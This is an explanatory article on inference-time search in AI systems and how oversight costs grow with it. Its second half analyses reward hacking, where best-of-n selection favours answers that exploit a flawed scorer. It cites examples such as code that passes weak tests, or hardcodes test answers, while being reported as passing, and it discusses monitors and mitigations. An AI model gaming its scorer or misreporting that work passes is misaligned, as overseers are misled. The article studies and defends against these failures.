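# When each request runs its own optimizer: how the costs of oversight grow

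## Search at answer time and what it means to oversee it

Inference-time optimization is computation that an AI system uses, after its training has ended, to find a better answer to one request. A request is a single task that a person or program sends to the system, such as answering a question, writing a function or proving a theorem. In the simplest case, a language model writes one reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the user gets that first attempt. Many systems now write pages of working before they answer, draft fifty answers and return one, or divide the task among several agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code editor or a web browser.

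*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference in notation. A model *f* with parameters θ receives an input *x*, and the system returns F(*f*<sub>θ</sub>, *x*; *c*), where *c* is the search budget, meaning how many samples, reasoning steps, rounds of checking or tool calls the system may use on this input. At the baseline value of *c*, the system returns the ordinary one-pass answer. The parameters stay frozen at every value of *c*, so any improvement comes from the extra search on this request.

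### Ways to search

The most direct way to use the budget is to let the model work for longer. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, where it can try a step, find a mistake and go back. Some systems add rounds in which the model criticises and revises its own draft. Developers can also control the length directly. In their survey, Niu and colleagues describe s1, a method that cuts the reasoning off at a fixed budget or extends it by inserting the word "Wait" so that the model continues. They also cite experiments in which accuracy first rose with the length of the reasoning and then fell, because early mistakes carried through everything after them.

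In best-of-*n*, the system draws *n* complete answers, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) write out the whole algorithm in five lines in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, and this simplicity is a large part of its appeal. The hard part is the scorer, which ranks or accepts candidates. It might be a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a second language model used as a judge, or a reward model, which developers train to predict which answers people would prefer. A majority vote among the candidates can also serve as the scorer if the answers are short enough to match against one another.

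Tree search scores answers before they are finished. The system proposes several next steps, an evaluator estimates how promising each partial solution is, and the search extends the good ones and backs out of the bad ones. This suits planning problems and puzzles, where partial solutions can be judged. A noisy evaluator can cause the search to abandon the only branch that leads to the answer.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of finished candidates and repeatedly has models rewrite the best ones. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced that May, applies this method to computer programs. Gemini models propose code, automated evaluators check it, and the most promising programs become the starting point for further changes. Google has since turned the method into a commercial service. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists a mixture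 of language models, a database of candidate programs and a component that selects and formats the prompts. The system also includes an evaluator, which somebody has to design to fit the problem.

The largest public example of a team of agents so far is probably a 2026 project in which Anthropic set dozens of copies of its model Claude to work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and the agents' task was to rewrite a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. This took them 11 days and about six billion tokens of output, and the result is 13 million lines long. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They did better once they had a shared graph of theorem statements, which they used to decide what to prove next.

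All of these methods use their budget serially, in parallel or in some mixture of the two. A serial search is one long attempt that builds on itself, while a parallel search is many separate attempts side by side. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a long attempt leaves an agent room to explore and repair its errors, while many short ones raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Users can now choose between them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, OpenAI introduced a "max" effort level that gives the model the most time to reason and an "ultra" mode that uses subagents. Google's Deep Think mode explores several hypotheses at once (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*). Since October, some ChatGPT subscribers have been able to send one request to several agents together, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI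 Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026).

Parallel attempts help less than a simple calculation suggests. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives this formula and warns that real samples are correlated. *Sample, Mix, or Verify* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how large the discrepancy can be. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by present standards, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would succeed on 96% of problems. The figure is 61% when calculated from the model's measured success rate on each problem. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, and a tenth attempt at those helps about as little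 as the first.

### One coding request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that splits a restaurant bill to the cent among several people, so that the shares add up to the total. The programmer supplies three tests: 10.00 between two people, 9.00 among three and 20.00 among four.

The assistant generates 50 versions of the function and scores each by how many of the three tests it passes. Suppose 38 versions fail at least one test and 12 pass all three. The assistant returns one of those 12 at random, and the programmer sees a single function with a note that all tests pass.

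The tests miss a rounding bug because all three bills divide evenly. A function that divides the total and rounds each share to the nearest cent passes them all, yet when three people split 10.00 it charges each of them 3.33 and loses a cent. If 9 of the 12 passing versions have this bug, the programmer gets a broken function three times out of four. Generating 500 versions would not help, since roughly 120 would pass and about 90 of those would have the bug. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the general point that drawing more samples does not lower the chance that a wrong answer passes the tests, so that chance caps accuracy however many are drawn.

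The proxy reward is the score the search can compute, in this case the number of tests passed. The true reward is the quality people want, in this case a function that splits bills correctly. Khalaf and colleagues treat the gap between them as unavoidable, because every practical scorer only approximates what people want. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the task well. The crudest version in the example would be a function that recognises the three test bills and returns the expected shares from a list. But the search can exploit a flaw even when no candidate is designed to cheat. The rounding bug is accidental, and the selection step ranks code containing it as high as correct code.

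Scorers can also reject correct answers. A fourth test might require the spare cent to go to the first person on the list, and it would then reject a correct function that gives the cent to the last. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, warned of both kinds of error in software tests. Such tests check only a program's external behavior and cover less than a proof checker does.

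The assistant can often write more tests, but a model that has misread the task is likely to misread it again when it writes them. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports an experiment on requests that contained a false premise. With 64 candidates per request, going from 5 model-written tests to 30 made almost no difference on one coding benchmark and a modest difference on another, because the new tests relied on the same premise as the old ones. Adding judges has a similar problem. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

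A search can find the right answer and still return a wrong one. Iyengar reports that on MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's samples included at least one correct answer for 98% of problems, but a majority vote over the samples picked a correct one for only about 43%. The model is old and majority voting is a weak scorer. A proof checker would close most of the gap, but most requests don't have one.

### Optimizing once, or every time

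Developers also optimize against imperfect scores during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, they adjust a model's parameters so that its answers score higher with a reward model without drifting too far from what the model produced before. Khalaf and colleagues point out that best-of-*n* pursues much the same objective by selecting answers instead of changing parameters, and that earlier work found the two to be equivalent in the limit. The scorer's flaws are a danger in both cases, but the methods differ in when the optimization happens and who can inspect the result before anyone relies on it.

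Training produces one set of parameters, which testers can examine for weeks before release. Much of what they learn holds for the millions of requests that follow, at least where those requests resemble the ones they tried. When the system optimizes separately for each request, it runs a new search against whatever scorer applies and returns the answer as soon as the search stops, leaving no time for similar testing. In the coding example, the programmer supplied the tests, so the assistant's developer had never seen them and could not have known in advance that they contained a gap.

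Zhao observes that computation used in training improves every later answer, while computation used on one query improves only that query. Niu and colleagues add that the gain does not accumulate by default, so a system may have to repeat the same search for the next user. This suggests that inspection does not accumulate either. Someone who reads one search and finds it sound has learned something about the system, but has not checked the next search. This conclusion is inferred from how such systems work, not measured.

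The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Reasoning models learn their search habits in training, so testers do see those habits. A developer can also run the complete system, with its scorer and budget, on thousands of sample requests to estimate how often it goes wrong. This works well as long as users bring similar scorers and budgets. A search also leaves a record of rejected candidates, their scores and the chain of thought, which people can read, whereas the effects of training are hard to read from a model's billions of parameters. The main worry is that reading the record takes work, and each new request adds more to read.

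### Four costs of oversight

Oversight means people checking whether a system is doing what they want, in time to act if it isn't. Overseeing a system that searches has four main costs.

One cost of oversight is computation for monitors. A monitor is a separate model or classifier that reads a system's reasoning, actions or output for signs of misbehaviour, and it needs processors too. A monitor would have had to process six billion tokens to read the whole Fermat project once.

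Oversight also delays the user when a check has to finish before the answer goes out or before an agent takes its next action. A long serial search may stop for such checks many times.

Better hardware reduces the work of human review less than it reduces other parts of oversight. Somebody reading the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof at a line a second, without sleeping, would need about 150 days. Nobody has to read it all, because Lean checks the logic and a separate tool confirmed that the agents proved the theorem mathematicians mean. Where no such checker exists, people have to do the reading. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a community effort to formalize the same theorem, calls checking mathematics from language models "typically an extremely costly human-led process".

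Fourth, search at answer time makes testing before release more expensive. When a model's ability depends on its search budget, a test at one budget measures its ability only at that budget. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if performance was still climbing when the test stopped. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies the release, therefore shows a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. Each point on such a curve requires another round of tests.

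For anyone who deploys these systems, it matters whether the work of each kind of oversight stays fixed as the search budget rises, grows in proportion, or grows faster than the search itself. Checking only the returned answer takes the same work after ten candidates as after ten thousand, if the answer is no longer than before. A monitor that reads every token once does ten times the work when the search produces ten times as much text. A monitor that compares every pair of candidates, for instance to detect signs that separate agents are coordinating, must examine 45 pairs for ten candidates and 4,950 for a hundred.

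## Why a stronger search exploits its scorer

A larger search budget gives overseers more to read and changes which answers users receive. Past some point, those answers can get worse while their scores keep rising. Best-of-*n* is the easiest method to analyse because a few lines of algebra fully describe it.

### How best-of-*n* shifts the answer

Each answer the model might give to a request can be ranked by proxy score, with the rank written as a fraction *u* between 0 and 1. An answer with *u* = 0.8 outscores 80% of what the model ordinarily writes for that request. If there are no ties, a single draw from the model is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. Replacing scores with ranks does not affect the search, since best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores.

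With *n* independent draws, the winner's rank is below *u* only if all *n* draws rank below *u*, which happens with probability *u*<sup>*n*</sup>. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is flat for a single draw and concentrates near 1 as *n* grows. The winner's average rank is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 0.5 for one candidate, 0.8 for four and 0.98 for 64. The winner also has an *n*/(*n* + 1) chance of outscoring one fresh draw from the model, because the fresh draw has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being the best of all *n* + 1 draws.

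Selection pressure is the distance between the returned answer and an ordinary one, and its usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after the search and its probability before, then average over the answers the search returns. In best-of-*n* the ratio at rank *u* is *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and log *u* averages −1/*n* for the winner, so

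KL = log *n* + (*n* − 1) × (−1/*n*) = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Four candidates give 0.64 nats, 64 give 3.17 and 1,000 give 5.91. Each doubling of *n* adds less than 0.7 nats, so selection pressure rises far more slowly than the compute needed to generate the candidates.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the model has a finite set of possible answers. In its example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. The search can at most double the chance of the better answer, however many candidates it draws, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among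 the *n* candidates, which is usually true for an essay but not for a yes-or-no question.

### The winner's curse

In best-of-*n*, an answer can rank first because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and every extra candidate gives the scorer another chance to overrate something. Khalaf and colleagues find that this is the same mechanism as the winner's curse in economics. When nobody knows what an auctioned item is worth, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated it most, so the winner overpays.

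Overrating alone does not make a search harmful, because the chosen answer can keep improving even as the scorer overrates it more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through a simple case in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. An answer's expected true reward then rises linearly with its score, with a slope equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the total variance. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in true reward. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of ten candidates scores about 2.2 above the average, and its true reward is about 1.1 above the average. With a hundred candidates, those figures rise to about 3.5 and 1.8.

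For the true reward to fall, the scorer has to be wrong in a particular place, among the answers it scores highest. Suppose the true reward equals *u* up to 0.95 and is zero above that. The top 5% of answers might be confident fabrications that a reward model happens to love. Averaging the true reward over the winner's density gives

average true reward = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>0.95</sup> *u* × *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*u* = *n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.95<sup>*n*+1</sup>.

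Choosing among more candidates helps by raising the factor *n*/(*n* + 1), but that factor soon levels off near 1. The flawed region does its damage through the factor 0.95<sup>*n*+1</sup>, which keeps shrinking as *n* grows.

| Candidates | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Requests that get a worthless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 19% |
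| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 56% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 96% |

Results are best with four candidates and worse than no search with 16. With 64, almost every user gets a worthless answer with a near-perfect score. Someone who looked only at the proxy column would see steady improvement. The scorer gives the correct score to 95% of the model's answers, so it would look rather good in a test on ordinary answers.

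Improving the scorer helps only modestly. If the flawed region covers a small fraction ε of answers, the peak occurs at roughly 1/√ε candidates. Shrinking the region fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, moves the peak only from 4 candidates to 31.

### How rare failures become common

The same arithmetic applies to a single rare flaw. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers contain a serious defect, and the scorer always ranks those answers first. The search then returns a defective answer whenever at least one is among its *n* candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 1% of requests with ten candidates, 9.5% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand. A tester who read a hundred answers generated without the search would have about a 90% chance of seeing no defect, but a user of best-of-100 would get a defective answer in about one request in ten.

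Best-of-*n* can make any given answer at most *n* times as likely as before, and at small *n* a defect at the top of the ranking comes close to that limit. The increase is smaller when the scorer favors the defect less strongly. If the defect is unrelated to the score, the search returns it in 0.1% of requests at every *n*. If the defective answers are scattered evenly through the top 1% of the ranking, they make up a tenth of that region, so the rate rises to 6.3% at a hundred candidates and never exceeds 10%.

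Tied scores also limit the damage. In the bill-splitting example, the rounding bug appeared in 18% of the candidates and 75% of those that passed the tests. Its share rose no further because all passing functions tied. A finer scorer, such as one that also rewarded short code, could have pushed the share towards 100% if the buggy versions were the shortest.

### When the true reward has to peak

Khalaf and colleagues aim to show that the rise and fall is not limited to particular examples. They consider any search with a single parameter, θ, where increasing θ raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. In best-of-*n*, θ is *n*. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when there is some value of θ beyond which every higher value gives a lower average true reward, even though the proxy reward and the divergence keep rising. They call the largest such value the hacking threshold.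 Taken literally, "largest" is a mistake, because every value past the peak also qualifies. In the rest of the paper, they use the peak itself, which is four candidates in the example above.

Their Theorem 1, which they title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", concerns the shape of the average true reward as the dial turns. Either it moves in one direction throughout, or it turns exactly once. The theorem has two conditions on the search:

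- Turning up the dial must shift probability towards higher scores in a consistent way, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one always increases with the score.
- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the dial must also increase with the score.

Best-of-*n* meets both conditions. Going from *n*<sub>1</sub> to *n*<sub>2</sub> candidates multiplies the density by (*n*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>)*u*<sup>*n*<sub>2</sub>−*n*<sub>1</sub></sup>, and the log of the density changes with *n* at the rate 1/*n* + log *u*. Both expressions increase with *u*. The true reward need only be bounded and non-negative.

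That last condition is too weak. If the top 0.1% of answers in the worked example are instead excellent, with a true reward of 1, the true reward is still bounded and non-negative. But its average now changes direction twice, rising to 0.62 at four candidates, falling to 0.09 at around 77 and climbing back to 0.63 at a thousand. The proof has a gap because it relies on a classical result about averaging a fixed function, while the function Khalaf and colleagues average changes with the dial.

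The conclusion does hold if the true reward itself turns at most once along the ranking, and the reason is easy to see. Write *r*(*u*) for the average true reward of answers at rank *u*. Integrating by parts gives the gain from adding one more candidate to *n*:

gain = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *r*′(*u*) *u*<sup>*n*</sup> (1 − *u*) d*u*.

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of the true reward, in which a sudden drop counts as a very steep negative slope. Suppose the true reward rises up to rank *s* and falls beyond it, so that slopes below *s* contribute gains and those above *s* contribute losses. Each further candidate multiplies the contribution at rank *u* by *u*, so the gains shrink to less than *s* times their former size, while the losses remain at least *s* times theirs. Once the losses outweigh the gains, they do so for every larger *n*.

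Khalaf and colleagues name four regimes in how answer quality changes with more search. In monotonic improvement, more search always helps. In reward hacking, it helps up to a threshold and then hurts. In reward grokking, it hurts at first and helps later. In immediate decline, any search makes the answers worse.

They sort cases into these regimes by the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the ranking, which can mislead. In the original worked example, the slope is 1 at the bottom and 0 at the top, which is listed in their table as monotonic improvement, although the true reward collapses. A better test comes from the formula for the gain. The gain from a second candidate equals twice the covariance between true reward and rank, so a second candidate helps exactly when the two correlate positively. If the true reward rises and then falls along the ranking, a positive correlation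 means reward hacking and a negative one means immediate decline. If it falls and then rises, a positive correlation means monotonic improvement and a negative one means grokking.

More search keeps helping as long as higher-scoring answers are, on average, at least as good as lower-scoring ones, all the way to the top of the ranking, so exploitation isn't inevitable. A sound proof checker meets this condition when the goal is a valid proof. So does the scorer with normally distributed noise, however noisy it is. With a pass-or-fail test suite, quality usually levels off on any one request, as it did with the bill-splitting tests. More search can do harm when a scorer keeps separating the top answers by differences that no longer track quality. A learned reward model can do this because it gives every answer its own score.

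Khalaf and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. In one, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy reward inversely related to the true reward only among the top-scoring responses. When this affected the top 5%, a softer selection rule yielded about 10% more true reward than best-of-*n* from roughly 50 candidates onwards. In another, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward peaked and then fell. Where the proxy was inversely related to the true reward throughout, it was best not to search at all. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the peak using a sample of answers with known true rewards.

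### What experiments have found

Experiments showed the rise and fall before anyone had a theorem about it. In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure how far one can optimize against a reward model before quality drops. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at that scale, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, then used the proxies to select answers while tracking the gold score.

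For best-of-*n* the gold score followed a simple curve. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence,

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The curve rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this form from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, about 6 nats, and then tested it with up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The prediction held. The fall also told them something about the scorer's errors, since normal noise alone would have let the gold score keep rising.

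Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than guessing. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence whether the model writing the answers had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so divergence in nats is a poor way to compare the two methods, though it is fair for comparing settings of one method.

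Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a scorer learns from *M* pairwise comparisons, and the search may use at most *K* nats. They prove that nobody can gain more than

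σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a constant factor, some choice of comparisons achieves this. When *K* is the smaller term, the search is the limit, and the gain grows with the square root of the divergence as it did at the start of Gao and colleagues' curves. When the logarithm is smaller, the data are the limit and further search buys nothing. The theorem sets a ceiling, so it does not by itself predict a fall. A fall comes from mistakes in the particular scorer.

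To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and drew up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while a straight line in *M* explained 57%. Plain log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better in some runs with noisy labels, so the experiment supports logarithmic growth much more strongly than the square root specifically. Either way, peak reward grows slowly with more data. Multiplying the data by 500 raises the square root of log *M* by only 40%. The "truth" in these experiments is another reward model, as it was in 2022, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

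### Is best-of-*n* a poor method?

Two theoretical papers that share an author, Adam Block, reach different conclusions about whether a search overshoots because of the method itself or only because of the choice of *n*.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge a search by its regret, meaning how much expected true reward it loses compared with some better policy for answering the same prompt. They assume that the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers is ε². They also use a coverage number *C*, which is small when the model already produces the better policy's answers reasonably often. For true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that the regret of best-of-*n* is at most

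*C*/*n* + ε√*n*.

The term *C*/*n* falls as the search finds better candidates. The term ε√*n* grows because of the amplification described above. If the search can make an answer *n* times as likely, a squared error of ε² among ordinary answers can become *n*ε² among selected ones. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which this damage occurs, so the bound is not merely pessimistic.

Even the best choice of *n* leaves a regret of order ε<sup>2/3</sup>, while the lower limit for any method is of order ε. With ε = 0.001, and ignoring other factors, these are 0.01 and 0.001. The paper attributes this gap to conflicting demands on *n*, which must be large to find good answers and small to avoid the scorer's mistakes. It proposes a more cautious selection rule with a separate setting for caution, and proves that this rule reaches the lower limit.

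In their theory, however, best-of-*n* with the right *n* is close to optimal under a stricter form of coverage, in which no answer is much more likely under the better policy than under the model. This includes tasks where answers are simply correct or incorrect and the better policy picks evenly among the correct ones.

In the experiments, the results depended heavily on the scorer. Using the weakest of four reward models to select among 8,192 candidates from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.6%. Using the other three raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. With the two strongest scorers, the cautious rule did no better than plain best-of-*n* on this test.

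Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, change both the assumptions and the measure of success. They judge a search by its win rate, the probability that its answer beats an ordinary one, with ties counting half. They also replace squared error with pairwise error, which is roughly how often the scorer and the true reward disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. They argue, sensibly, that developers mostly train reward models on comparisons, so the numerical scale means little. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the answers that best-of-*n* chooses.

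Under these definitions, best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The conclusion changes because Huang and colleagues' lower bounds depend on a small set of answers that the model rarely produces and whose true reward is very high. Missing these answers lowers expected reward a lot but barely lowers the win rate.

Win rate also ignores how much better or worse an answer is. A slightly better answer counts the same as a vastly better one, and a disastrous answer counts the same as any other loss. If a defect occurs in 0.1% of answers and always gets the top score, and the scorer is right about everything else, best-of-100 has a win rate of about 90% while returning the defect in nearly one request in ten. That might be acceptable for a chatbot's prose style, but not for an agent with access to a company's payments. For such an agent, expected reward with a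 heavy penalty for disasters is the better guide. Sriraman and Block acknowledge this limit and prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a small loss of expected reward.

They also agree that best-of-*n* remains open to hacking, since their bound contains a term proportional to *n* times the pairwise error. Their remedy is to draw many candidates and return one at random from the top 1/*M*, for a fixed *M*. In the worked example, choosing at random from the top quarter of a very large pool gives an average true reward of 0.68, compared with best-of-*n*'s peak of 0.62. Enlarging the pool further does not lower it. But *M* still has to suit the scorer. Choosing from the top twentieth gives an average true reward of exactly zero, because those candidates all come from the flawed region.

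Despite their different verdicts, both papers find that best-of-*n* is near-optimal for right-or-wrong tasks when *n* is well chosen, and that too large an *n* does damage. A deployer can't determine the threshold from either result, because it depends on the scorer's errors on each request. Huang and colleagues warn that the threshold may be impossible to know in practice, especially prompt by prompt.

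## Choosing how hard to search

A deployer who can't know the exact hacking threshold can still estimate it, or use a selection rule that does less damage when the estimate is wrong. Limiting tokens or money helps only indirectly, because the same number of candidates can be safe with one scorer and harmful with another. Researchers have proposed several methods that act on selection pressure directly.

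### Softer selection

Soft best-of-*n* draws and scores *n* candidates as usual, then picks one by a weighted lottery. A candidate with score *r*<sub>*i*</sub> wins with probability

*e*<sup>λ*r*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>λ*r*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + *e*<sup>λ*r*<sub>*n*</sub></sup>).

λ is an inverse temperature, so lowering the temperature raises λ and makes the lottery favor high scores more strongly. Suppose four candidates have scores of 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.98. At λ = 0 each has a 25% chance, and the user gets an ordinary answer. At λ = 5 their chances are 1%, 6%, 27% and 66%. At λ = 20 the top candidate is chosen 97% of the time, which is nearly plain best-of-*n*.

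If the scores are ranks between 0 and 1, the lottery limits selection pressure. However many candidates the system draws, no answer becomes more than about λ/(1 − *e*<sup>−λ</sup>) times as likely as before. At λ = 4.6, that limit is a little under five. If a defect appears in 0.1% of answers and always gets the top score, best-of-1,000 returns it in 63% of requests, while the lottery returns it in about 0.5%.

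The lottery compares less favorably with best-of-*n* when *n* is chosen carefully. In the earlier example, where the scorer gives its highest scores to a worthless 5% of answers, best-of-64 has an average true reward of 0.04. A lottery over the same 64 candidates at λ = 4.6 raises this to 0.59, but plain best-of-4 reaches 0.62 with a sixteenth of the candidates. In this example, then, the lottery reduces the harm from drawing too many candidates, but it adds a second setting, λ, to tune. If the lottery uses raw scores, the right λ also depends on their scale, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ.

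Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson to get back to a single setting. The system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many candidates and returns the highest-scoring one. Averaging the best-of-*n* density over the random *n* gives a density of (μ*u* + 1)*e*<sup>μ(*u*−1)</sup> at rank *u*.

This density nearly matches the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. The exact optimum multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*<sup>λ*r*</sup> and rescales, but sampling from it directly would require summing over every possible continuation of a text. When rewards are expressed as ranks, Best-of-Poisson achieves the same average proxy reward as the optimum with at most 0.007 nats more divergence. It also lets a deployer adjust the pressure smoothly, whereas *n* can only change in whole steps.

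Drawing a random number of candidates doesn't protect against a bad scorer, though. The average true reward under Best-of-Poisson is a weighted average of the values for each fixed *n*, so it can't exceed the highest of those values. In the example, it peaks at about 0.60, with an average of 4.5 candidates, while always drawing four gives 0.62.

### Finding the stopping point

HedgeTune, from the same paper, chooses *n*, λ or μ from data. A developer collects a set of answers and gives each one two scores, the proxy reward and a trusted measure of quality. The algorithm turns the proxy scores into ranks and looks for the setting at which a small increase no longer changes the average true reward. For best-of-*n*, with *r*(*u*) for the true reward at rank *u*, that means solving

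∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *r*(*u*) (1 + *n* ln *u*) *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*u* = 0.

Raising *n* slightly moves probability from ranks below *e*<sup>−1/*n*</sup> to ranks above it. With four candidates, this dividing rank is 0.78. The equation holds when the true reward gained above the dividing rank equals the true reward lost below it. In the worked example, the solution is *n* = 3.94, which rounds to the correct answer of four.

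The calibration happens once and needs only the pairs of scores, not access to the model. However, the equation also holds at the bottom of a dip, so in the earlier variant where the top 0.1% of answers are excellent, a root-finding routine could return either the peak at four candidates or the low point at around 77. Plotting the whole curve avoids this and takes little extra work, because one pool of labelled answers gives an estimate for every *n* up to the size of the pool.

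Khalaf and colleagues tested the method in the two experiments described earlier, using Pythia, a family of small open language models. In the synthetic experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote summaries of a single Reddit post, and the researchers reversed the proxy for the top 20%, 15%, 10% or 5% of them. The gain of about 10% in the mildest case was for soft best-of-*n* with a tuned λ over plain best-of-*n* with roughly 50 or more candidates. "Reward" here meant the probability of beating a randomly chosen answer's true reward by at least 10%. Because λ was tuned and *n* was not, the gain measures how much a deployer recovers after choosing too large an *n*.

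The second experiment used reward models whose errors had arisen on their own. These proxies had only 44 million parameters, and a larger reward model, treated as the ground truth, labelled their training data. Hacking was more pronounced when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, to imitate disagreement among human raters, and when the proxies had less training data. Where hacking occurred, a tuned lottery reached the same peak as a tuned best-of-*n* and then stayed nearly flat as *n* grew.

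Each experiment involves only one prompt or one type of task, and the models are tiny by current standards. The results show that the calibration works when its assumptions hold, but not how often a strong model with a modern scorer needs it.

Calibration can adjust more than the strength of the search. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) add a second weight to the lottery, which controls how much the choice relies on the model's own confidence in each candidate. They also let the weight on the scorer go negative, which helps when a scorer is reliably wrong. In a test on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, they fitted the weights on 200 labelled examples and paired a 7-billion-parameter model with an artificial scorer of varying accuracy. Once the scorer's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, a version close to HedgeTune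 ignored the scorer, while the full method did better by giving it a negative weight. They call the work a proof of concept.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) offers a different diagnosis. A reward model is fairly accurate on answers like those it was trained on, but a large search turns up odd answers for which its scores are unreliable. The paper's method, called caution, lowers the score of a candidate that looks unfamiliar.

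The system measures an answer's familiarity with a second network, smaller than the reward model. This network is trained on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the internal representation that the reward model forms partway through processing an answer. Its predictions are accurate for answers like those and poor for strange ones. The system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest result. Training the network requires prompts but no labels of right and wrong.

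On GSM8K, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writing the answers, selection by the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With caution, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. Selecting by familiarity alone gave 80.3% with 512 candidates, so the familiarity term accounts for most of the improvement at that number.

On harder tasks, searching more with the reward model reduced accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the accuracy of its choices fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% with 512 candidates. Adding caution limited the drop to 11.0%, and choosing by familiarity alone kept accuracy at 22.1%. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, so it was also working outside its training domain, but its performance degraded less.

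Some of the improvement comes from formatting. The tasks required a final answer in a set form, and the reward model gave high scores to long worked solutions that left it out. One such solution, also wrong, ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. Ignoring a format instruction is a fault, but the results don't show how much of the gain would remain if every candidate followed the format.

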